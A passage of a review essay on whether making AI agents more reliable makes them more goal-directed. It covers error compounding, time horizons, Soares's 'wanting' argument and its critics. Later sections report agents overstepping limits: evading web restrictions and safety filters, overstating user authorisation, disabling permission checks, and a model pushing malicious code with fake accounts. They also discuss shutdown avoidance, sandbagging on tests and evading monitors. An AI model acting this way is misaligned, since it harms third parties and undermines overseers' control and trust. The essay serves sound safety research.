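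Writers disagree most about unity of aims. Sohl-Dickstein argues that the usual fear of misaligned AI assumes "supercoherence", meaning behaviour far more coherent than any person's or institution's. In his view, an AI system that pursued no consistent goal would cause harm more like an industrial accident, and developers would see the incoherence at every stage rather than be surprised by it late. Critics reply that a messy agent can still be dangerous. One commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that people sabotage themselves all the time, yet the fate of gorillas depends on humans. Soares also expects an AI system to aim at a tangle of things that happened to go along with success in training, rather than at a single clean goal.

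Sohl-Dickstein concedes part of this in his essay. He treats an entity's effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability grew tenfold while the fraction fell from 0.8 to 0.4, effectiveness would still grow fivefold. The critics are therefore right that a takeover would not need supercoherence, and a capable enough agent could succeed despite some self-defeating choices.

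The agent would still need some unity of aims, and how much depends on the plan. If it could carry out the whole plan in one run, it would have to keep its aim only for that run. If the plan needed many runs, or many copies of a model, they would have to share an aim or pass it on, for instance in notes that later runs read. The instruction-following model would do this only if a person instructed it to. An agent that behaved well in tests in order to act differently later would also need an aim that lasted from the tests to the later setting.

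Conflicting drives could be a safeguard. In a review of Soares's essay, Byrnes suggests that an AI system might want both to complete a long task and to act with integrity, with the second desire winning when the two conflict. But this works only if the second desire is good and strong enough. An agent with two conflicting harmful aims might get less done, but it would have no reason to leave people in control.

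## How fewer errors lengthen the tasks an agent can finish

Premise 1 of the worry holds that reliability work lengthens the tasks that agents can finish. The basic argument for it assumes that a task has n steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the agent finishes with probability p^n. When p is 0.99, the agent finishes a task of about 69 steps in half of its attempts. Raising p to 0.999 increases that length to about 693 steps.

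That improvement adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test made of single steps, so progress seems to be levelling off, but it lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an agent that gets each step right with probability p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles that number, whatever success rate the user requires.

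The rule assumes that the agent is equally likely to make a mistake at every step, that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects them. Much of the dispute over premise 1 is about what happens when these assumptions fail.

### Agents with a half-life

Most real tasks do not divide neatly into steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. They timed people and ran AI models on the same tasks, then fitted a curve of success against task length. Leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes.

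The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's data. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, its hazard rate is constant, and its success rate falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its time horizon. An agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks. Setting S(t) to 0.99 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145h, so tasks must be about one sixty-ninth as long for the agent to complete 99% of them instead of half. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

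Ord found that this curve fitted the results on METR's 170 tasks roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. The match was loose, though. Given Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes, the curve predicted 80% success on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated 80% success on 15-minute tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

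If that is right, halving the hazard rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish at any given success rate. An agent would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about six doublings after it reached 50%. That delay is roughly three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, but under two years at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

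People did better on long tasks than they would have with a constant hazard rate. They completed half of the tasks that took about an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, compared with the 6% expected at a constant rate. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, though the figures also mixed people of different abilities.

### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

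In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It adds an exponent, which can be written a:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^a)

The hazard rate is constant when a is 1, falls as the task goes on when a is below 1, and rises when a is above 1. When the rate falls, an agent that has completed the early part of a task without failing is more likely to get through the next part. Hamilton's estimates of a were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, but the value of a had barely changed over the years.

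A falling failure rate helps an agent on very long tasks but hurts it on short ones, because more of the failures come early. With a = 0.6, an agent would complete 6% of tasks ten times as long as its horizon, compared with 0.1% at a constant rate. But the task length it completes 99% of the time would drop to about 1/1,160 of its horizon, or 84 seconds for a 27-hour horizon. Ord warned against relying on such numbers, since METR's own curve fits about equally well and gives a 99% length 20 times higher.

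The exponent a also determines how much removing errors lengthens the tasks an agent can finish. Cutting the hazard rate to a tenth throughout a task multiplies that length by 10^(1/a), which is 10 when the rate is constant (a = 1) and about 46 when a is 0.6. A hazard rate that falls as the task goes on would therefore strengthen premise 1.

Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that weakens this argument. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include a very hard one, and perhaps the hardest one decides the outcome. In Hilton's model, the task gets one random number per subtask, and the agent gets more random numbers the more skilled it is. The agent succeeds if it has the highest number. Since every number is equally likely to be the highest, the agent's chance of success is its share of all the numbers. An agent would then succeed 80%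 of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. This fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached 80% at 15 minutes and has a horizon of 59 minutes, better than Ord's curve does. Hilton's model also predicts that success falls with task length at a slope of 1, and the measured slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13.

On this account, removing slips on easy steps would not lengthen the tasks an agent can finish unless the agent also got better at the hardest steps. Hilton did not think this was the whole truth, because agents do fail on easy subtasks, though they also sometimes recover from small errors that Ord's model would treat as fatal.

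*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves cannot settle whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls during a task. The curves compare different tasks, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. An agent would complete 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate falls by more than half over the first four hours but by only a fifth over the next four, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from easy ones. Anyone fitting a single curve to these results would find a falling failure rate, even though the rate is constant within every task.

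Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in a single run of a two-hour task, however mixed the tasks are. If the rate rises during a task, the single-run task with the same success rate will be shorter than two hours, and if the rate falls, it will be longer. Zhao applied this comparison to about 64,000 runs that METR has published and found no model whose hazard rate clearly fell. The rate appeared to rise for all five leading models in the older of two data releases. The evidence of a rise was weaker in the newer release, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

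These results depend on three assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify: repeated runs are independent, the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and a long task behaves like a short one continued. An apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for an AI model grows faster than human time does. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

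The competing accounts imply very different benefits from removing errors. The middle column assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard, except in Hilton's model, where difficulty varies by design.

| Account | Length completed 99% of the time, as a share of the horizon | Effect of removing nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 1/69 | Tasks 10 times as long |
| Falling hazard rate (a = 0.6) | 1/1,160 | Tasks 46 times as long |
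| Rising hazard rate (a = 2) | 1/8 | Tasks 3 times as long |
| Hardest subtask decides | 1/99 | None, unless the agent gets better at the hardest subtasks |

Three of the four support premise 1 and differ only over the size of the gain. In the fourth, the gain depends on why agents fail. METR's repeated runs give Hilton's view some support. Zhao reports that a model's runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. This suggests a sharp line between tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, although occasional slips can also produce unanimous failure. An agent that slips once in every hundred steps will fail practically every run of a thousand-step task, each time in a different place. To tell slips from inability, researchers need a task in which the agent can certainly do every step.

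### Adding up a long list

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which language models only had to carry out a plan, because the prompt supplied the whole plan and all the knowledge needed. They gave the models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

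All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, about half of its attempts would have lasted 69 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge or cleverness. Since no subtask was hard, this result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that only the hardest subtask matters.

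Accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals at a chosen rate into the record of earlier turns that the model could see. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model erred at turn 100. Even very large models, which were almost perfect after an error-free record, did worse after one with errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning and think it may arise because language models learn to continue text in the way it began. Because one error makes later errors more likely, it does more harm than the formula implies, and preventing it helps correspondingly more.

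Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Telling ordinary models to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem, but removing earlier turns from their context helped.

The team then measured how many words leading models could look up and add in a single reply while being right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors were constant and independent, these results would imply per-step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that would be hard to detect by testing single steps. Both models are more than a year old. The task is also artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that improving on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which offer many possible actions and several workable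 plans.

### A million steps without an error

Besides using a better model, developers can lengthen the tasks an agent can finish by correcting the model's errors from outside. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

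Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle so that each call to the model made a single move. The call received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For every move, the system collected answers until one led all others by three votes. It threw out any answer that was badly formatted or unusually long, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

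If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of d votes selects the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). A single agent that errs once in a thousand steps would fail long before the end of the puzzle. At the same error rate per vote, a system that requires a lead of three votes makes about one wrong move in a billion and finishes the puzzle 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs a few more votes per step but not a better model.

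Voting did little in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, which applied it to the total after many additions. A possible reason, from Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, is that entirely correct sequences become rarer as the number of steps between votes grows, and the cost of finding one by voting rises exponentially.

This is the clearest demonstration that reliability engineering alone can lengthen the tasks an agent can finish, but it needed unusually favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy, which gave each move one right answer. A few lines of text described the position completely, and software could compare votes exactly. Errors were also mostly independent, although one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Writing a large program or running a company has few of these features, and the hard part is often working out what the steps are.

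### When a small mistake ends the run

In Vending-Bench, the simulated vending machine business, every model Backlund and Petersson tested had runs that collapsed. This usually happened after the agent tried to stock the machine in the morning with goods that arrived later that day. The agent only had to wait, but in one run Claude 3.5 Haiku sent the supplier daily legal threats about goods that had already arrived, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second. In another, o3-mini began typing its tool requests as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. More memory did not solve the problem, since GPT-4o mini did worse with it.

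The compounding formula doesn't describe these runs well. Under the formula, the misread date would be the fatal error, but the agent's reaction destroyed the business, and the misreading itself did no lasting harm. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after declaring the business a failure and producing useless messages for hundreds of turns. It looked again at the delivery email, worked out what had happened and resumed selling. Agents that recover like this could finish longer tasks without making fewer mistakes.

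Backlund and Petersson saw the connection to premise 1 and warned that developers who tune their systems to do well on such a benchmark may advance the abilities it is meant to give warning of, including the ability to acquire money. They thought measuring these abilities was worth the risk. The benchmark's successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark.

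### Time horizons at the end of 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that agents' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the hazard rate were constant within tasks, this doubling would mean that agents' failures per hour of human work were halving just as fast.

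The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, including the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

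Agents also perform worse on tasks without checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. So reliability work may still greatly improve agents in ordinary use, even where they already do well on benchmarks.

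None of this shows how much of the growth came from fewer errors and how much from greater skill. Kwa and colleagues thought it came mainly from greater reliability and adaptability to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. This judgement favours premise 1. It covers models only up to 2025, but it comes from the group that made the measurements.

### Which methods lengthen tasks

Premise 1 holds for tasks made of steps that an agent can already do. The premise is weak when an agent fails because it cannot do one of the steps. Reliability methods also differ in how much they lengthen the tasks an agent can finish, and some do not lengthen them at all.

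Training agents to notice and repair their mistakes has the widest effect, because it works even when nobody has divided the task into steps. Self-conditioning and the Vending-Bench collapses both suggest that most of the harm from a mistake comes from what the agent does next. Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the models Sinha and colleagues tested. Developers adopted such reasoning to make models more capable, so they didn't need a safety motive.

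Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap* and concluded that the software around the model often limits how long a task an agent can complete more than the model does. Retries and automatic checks therefore lengthen tasks wherever a program can recognise a bad result. Voting at every step does so if the right answer is the most common one. Saved states lengthen tasks if the agent can restore one and carry on. If only a person can restore them, they limit the damage but the run still ends.

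Robustness to reworded instructions has a smaller effect on the length of tasks an agent can finish. An agent that misreads its instructions usually does so at the start, so removing that risk raises its success rate by about the same factor on short and long tasks. Robustness to failing tools helps more on longer tasks, because they call more tools and any call can fail.

Better calibration by itself changes only the confidence an agent reports. It lets the agent finish longer tasks when the agent uses its uncertainty to decide what to recheck. Abstention and permission gates instead shorten the work an agent completes alone, because they stop the agent and bring in a person.

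## Whether finishing long tasks requires pursuing goals

Agents that notice and repair their mistakes can finish longer tasks. Premise 2 of the worry adds that such agents are more goal-directed, since repairing a mistake means returning to a target. The best-known argument for this comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he calls the link almost a tautology. Critics accept part of his argument, and much of the dispute is about whether an agent's goals outlast its task.

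### Soares's argument

An agent doing a long task can't see everything that might affect it, so it will run into problems nobody planned for. Suppose a company gives an agent a month to move its customer records to a new system. Halfway through, a supplier changes its software, and a third of the records turn out to be in a format nobody mentioned. The agent has to work out what happened, find a solution and go back to moving records. If each surprise led it to pursue something else, it would seldom finish anything.

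An agent that keeps returning to its target like this wants, in Soares's behavioural sense, to reach it. He treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree, so an agent can be partly goal-oriented.

He then argues, while admitting he has even less support for this, that the target need not be the one the developer trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. Those things used to lead to descendants, until people invented birth control. An agent trained to finish tasks might likewise pursue things that merely went along with finishing them. If its developers noticed and tried to shut it down, they would be one more of the obstacles that training had made it very good at getting past.

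Soares has argued that people can't avoid this by having an AI system write out the whole plan in advance for them to check and carry out, because the plan would be too big. A plan for a series of experiments would have to cover every possible result, and a surprising result may call for ideas that nobody can have before seeing it. Something has to keep making decisions as events unfold, which is also why a chess program can't list its moves before the game starts.

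The argument's early steps are hard to dispute, because they mostly describe what success at a long task involves. The argument is less secure when it infers that an agent that works around a stalled data transfer would also work around a developer trying to shut it off. An agent could be excellent at getting round faulty software and still treat an instruction to stop as the end of the job.

Steven Byrnes, whose review appears below the essay, thinks its main point is right but not new. The point is that building the driven AI investors want also removes what reassures people who fear a takeover. He sees the same pattern in the ability that lets a model find solutions nobody had thought of, which people admire, and unintended ways to get a high score, which they complain about.

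Byrnes describes three ways to avoid disaster. First, the agent could have a desire to act with integrity that can override its task. Second, developers might design the agent's goal so that turning on people never looks attractive to it, even in situations unlike its training. One proposal is to reward steps that a person approves of instead of final results. Byrnes considers this sound in principle but doubtful in practice. Third, people could decline to build AI systems that pursue distant goals on their own, and keep a person involved throughout. This would mean giving up much of the unsupervised work that makes reliable agents valuable.

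### Answering a question and wanting the answer

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares's argument switches between two meanings of "want". A language model asked how to achieve X will suggest good ways to do it and revise them when something goes wrong. Asked a minute later how to achieve Y, it will help just as well, even if Y is the opposite of X. By Soares's definition the model wants things, but whoever writes the prompt decides what it wants. The case for a takeover depends on agents whose aims people cannot set and who would undermine tests and safety measures to protect those aims, and skill at getting around obstacles doesn't establish that an agent is like this.

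Christiano did expect more capable models to be more likely to want things in the dangerous sense, but for a different reason. Training that rewards a model in many kinds of situations could teach it to want the reward itself, or something that reliably leads to the reward. This could happen even if the model were trained only on short tasks. If he is right, the length of task an agent can finish is a poor guide to whether it has its own goals. Retries and voting, which change the software around the model but not its training, would then do little to create such goals.

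One reply to Christiano accepted that there is danger only if people cannot notice and control what an AI system wants, but argued for keeping this condition out of the definition of wanting. It is better to ask first whether wants come with long-task ability, and then whether people will be able to see and change them. Separating these questions resolves much of the disagreement. Soares has a good case that the wants appear, in his behavioural sense, but Christiano also argues well that we can infer little from this about who controls them.

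Another commenter described how an agent could finish long tasks without caring how they turn out. To train an agent to work toward an objective for six months, a developer could have a person review each hour of its work and rate how well the actions seem to serve the objective. Training on these ratings would teach the agent to do what a reviewer would approve of in the next hour, and it need not want anything further in the future. Companies are somewhat similar, since they complete projects that take years even though many employees mainly want to satisfy a boss.

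Reviewers using this method can miss good ideas whose benefits only appear later, and the commenter did not say how large that loss would be. But rewarding results is expensive when each one takes months to arrive. Premise 2 may therefore depend more on how developers train agents for long tasks than on how long the tasks are.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, asked Soares for predictions and offered his own. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025, judges in a blind comparison would prefer an AI-written novel to a random one from an American bookstore at least half the time. If that happened, he was 85% confident that a model about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, without goals that carry over from one situation to another. He expected most of an agent's drive to come from surrounding software that prompts the model to plan, criticise its plan and try again. Turner admitted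 that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept, and someone replied that this was almost the whole disagreement. The date has passed, but even an excellent AI novel would not show whether the model that wrote it had lasting goals.

### Coherent runs and coherent minds

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn doubts that the drive for capable AI will produce AI with unified aims. People who want to get more done earn money, befriend the powerful and take courses, while people who want to be less divided go on long walks to reflect, try very different ways of living or take psychedelic mushrooms. These activities hardly overlap, and some conflict. Becoming capable mostly requires learning about the world, while becoming unified requires knowing oneself and being able to change oneself, and no mind has unlimited time for both. Children and language models also absorb a tangle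 of habits from others long before they can reflect on them.

1a3orn calls this an analogy, not a conclusive argument. Commenters pointed out that very successful people rarely work against themselves, at least while pursuing something definite such as money. One observed that a person multiplying two ten-digit numbers is extremely coherent for the 20 minutes it takes, even if they are divided the rest of the time.

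Thane Ruthenis generalised this point, arguing that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than minds. Anything that carries out a complicated task has to aim all its actions at the result. The more actions the task involves and the longer it lasts, the more the process carrying it out will resemble an agent with that task as its goal. 1a3orn largely agreed, but added that a coherent process doesn't require a coherent mind inside it. A calculator has no preferences about the outside world, but an engineer can build a calculator into a guidance system that steers toward a target. Similarly, one run of a model could steer persistently toward one result and then stop, and the next run of the same model could do something quite different.

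Premise 2 is hard to deny as a claim about individual runs. An agent that finishes a month's work despite surprises is goal-directed for that month. The premise is much less secure when applied to models, because finishing the work does not show that the model has any aim that continues after the work is done.

Ruthenis thinks such aims would develop eventually. In his view, the parts of a mind that plan for the long term will bring its short-sighted impulses under control, because impulses without long-term goals do nothing to shape the future. 1a3orn replied that this depends on circumstances, since training might reward short-term behaviour and the other impulses might together override the one that plans ahead.

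A run that ends with its task can still be dangerous. An agent on a month-long run couldn't finish its task if it were shut down, so it would have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it had no wish to exist afterwards. Some tasks, such as running a business, have no natural end. Developers are also working on models that keep learning while in use, which would connect separate runs even more than stored notes do. 1a3orn doubts that anyone will need to connect runs in this way, and suspects that an agent running far longer than it ever did in training would be more likely to drift off task than to stay on it. If so, people working on reliability would try to remove that limit.

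A run could also be dangerous without a unified mind behind it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers an AI system that acts on learned rules of thumb rather than a consistent set of goals. Training selects these rules for their usefulness, and gaining power is useful for most goals, so the rules could include seeking power. This argument shows that training could produce power-seeking rules, but not that it usually will.

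### Preferences about what happens after the task

According to 1a3orn, current models show little sign of lasting aims, since they mostly carry out each instruction and don't try to get more tasks. 1a3orn allows for a few exceptions, such as Claude Opus 3.

Bronson Schoen, who tests models for hidden aims, disagreed and cited ablations, experiments that change one part of a test at a time to see which parts affect the behaviour. Schoen and colleagues ran them on OpenAI's o3 in a 2025 study, and an earlier study ran them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Schoen argued that neither following instructions nor being confused was enough to explain what the models did, and that the explanation also had to include preferences about what would happen after the current run. In further tests, models gave up reward within a run, which is hard to explain if their preferences concern only that run. Failing a test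 on purpose in order to be released later would be an example of giving up reward in this way.

If 1a3orn is right, training on longer tasks will produce only longer runs. Schoen expects it to also produce longer-lasting preferences, because a model that works on something for weeks has to consider what happens weeks later. The ablations did not vary the length of the training tasks, so they can't show which view is correct. They are evidence against the claim that models never look beyond the current instruction. But a preference that appears in a test for hidden aims may not be stable, and Mikaelson and colleagues found few coherent preferences when they offered models trade-offs over shutdown and oversight. Both models in the ablations are also old now.

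### Measuring persistence

Everitt and colleagues found that models' persistence and skill do not always rise and fall together, as they should if goal-directedness and ability at long tasks were the same thing. Their score compares a model's results with what its own skills would allow. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers of blocks, but when they also had to plan the towers, they did no better than other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not complete the larger task perfectly either, but they came close to using all the skill they had, even though the software replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupted with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

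Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level of its full ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and in mostly the same order for willingness to rebuild a collapsed tower. This suggests that persistence is a fairly stable property of a model, which developers could measure and perhaps adjust separately from skill.

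But the study used a single toy world and left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions. It also measured only how hard a model pursued the goal in its prompt. Christiano would call this the harmless kind of wanting, and the score cannot detect the harmful kind.

A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether an agent is drawn to things it wasn't asked to get. A small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a maze to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it took the one with the key about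 two-thirds of the time.

This resembles, on a tiny scale, what Soares predicts about agents pursuing things that usually accompany success. But the attraction was weak, and the agent still almost always reached the goal in the maze without a door. The prompt also explained what keys and doors do, so the agent may have taken the key's presence as a hint.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could still complete a coding step after researchers had started the code wrongly for them. They succeeded about 63% of the time after an easy false start and about 15% after a hard one. Signals inside the models often identified the right next step even when the code they wrote failed to carry it out. The models were fairly small and could not reason before answering, which probably made the task much harder. Still, the result suggests that a model can represent its target without being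 able to get back to it after a false start. Teaching agents to recover in this way is a large part of reliability work.

### Agents that overstep limits to finish a task

Leading agents in 2026 are far more persistent. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 in June why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, and then leaving his computer. He came back to find that the agent had opened his browser and gone to the faulty part of the page, although he hadn't told it to control a browser. It then opened a test page in a second browser and ran a short program to find that browser's window. Nobody had forbidden any of this, and it is a good example of the behaviour that Soares calls wanting.

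The same habit can lead an agent to overstep its limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around restrictions on its web tool, or found a way to access data that required a token or a fee. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world effects.

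Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing an aim of its own. Monitoring found no long-running strategic deception, but this is weaker evidence than it would be for a model worse at avoiding detection, because this model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks unnoticed.

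The card also gives some evidence that overstepping does not always grow with ability. Mythos 5.1 was better than its predecessor at long tasks, yet less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. In June Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Developers also train models to respect limits, so comparing successive releases cannot isolate the effect of longer tasks.

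The most serious case came to light in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

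The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, so a misunderstanding might seem to explain this. That explanation is plausible for four earlier incidents, in which Claude gained access to outside systems after being wrongly told that it had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records of model activity found no others as severe.

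It is less convincing for the AISI case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model had invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

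These findings count against Byrnes's hope that a desire to act with integrity will override the task. The model could recognise the harm when asked, but recognising it often didn't stop the model. Still, it was pursuing the goal AISI had set, and it overstepped in only about a fifth of the original runs. The incident is therefore good evidence that a run can be dangerous while it lasts, but it does little to show that the model had an aim of its own.

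### Comparing models before and after training

Researchers could test premise 2 directly by training one copy of a model on long tasks and another on short ones, then comparing how the two respond when a person tries to stop or restrict them. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The closest experiments examine other kinds of training.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points during its training, on the same 76 prompts. Another AI model judged whether the replies showed reasoning such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of replies that did was 25% after the model had learned from example answers and 38% after training on which of two answers was better. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems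 with checkable answers, then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger version of the model, the share fell from 36% after learning from example answers to 22% at the end of reinforcement learning.

This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily makes models more inclined to seek power. The exact figures are uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of replies on average, and on 55% at the peak. Replies were also limited to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which could have cut off some of the reasoning of a model trained to think at length. Above all, the study examined what the model wrote in single replies, not what it did when it met an obstacle.

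Training models to act can weaken their safeguards even when the task is harmless. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to use a search tool usually turned harmful requests into harmless searches. But this protection failed if a prompt made a model search before it could refuse, and further training made its searches more harmful. Penalizing such searches restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy.

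In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers deliberately rewarded bad behaviour in models already trained for good character. Rewarding them for not refusing under certain conditions made every model take harmful actions more often in tests of agents, and rewarding them for cheating on tasks did so slightly. Extreme general misalignment stayed close to zero. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found that beneficial traits also carried over to other situations when rewarded, which gives some support to Byrnes's first way out.

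The effect of reinforcement learning in these experiments depended heavily on what was rewarded. That fits Christiano's account better than Soares's. But none of the experiments set out to train agents on tasks lasting days or weeks, where Soares's argument is strongest.

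## Whether the remaining errors are random or systematic

Removing an agent's random errors leaves the systematic ones, which it makes every time. Some of these are gaps in skill, such as a sum the agent always gets wrong. Others could come from pursuing a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether random or systematic errors dominate as models grow and tasks lengthen. They expect random errors to cause something like industrial accidents, and systematic errors to look like competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

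### Splitting error into two parts

The researchers use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average output and the right one. Variance is how widely the outputs scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and gave it the same task repeatedly. They define a model's error-incoherence as its variance divided by its total error. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when its mistakes cancel out on average.

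Suppose an agent has to price a product that should cost $10. Its prices average $10.20, so the squared bias is 0.04. Their standard deviation is $0.40, so the variance is 0.16. The total error is 0.20, and error-incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8.

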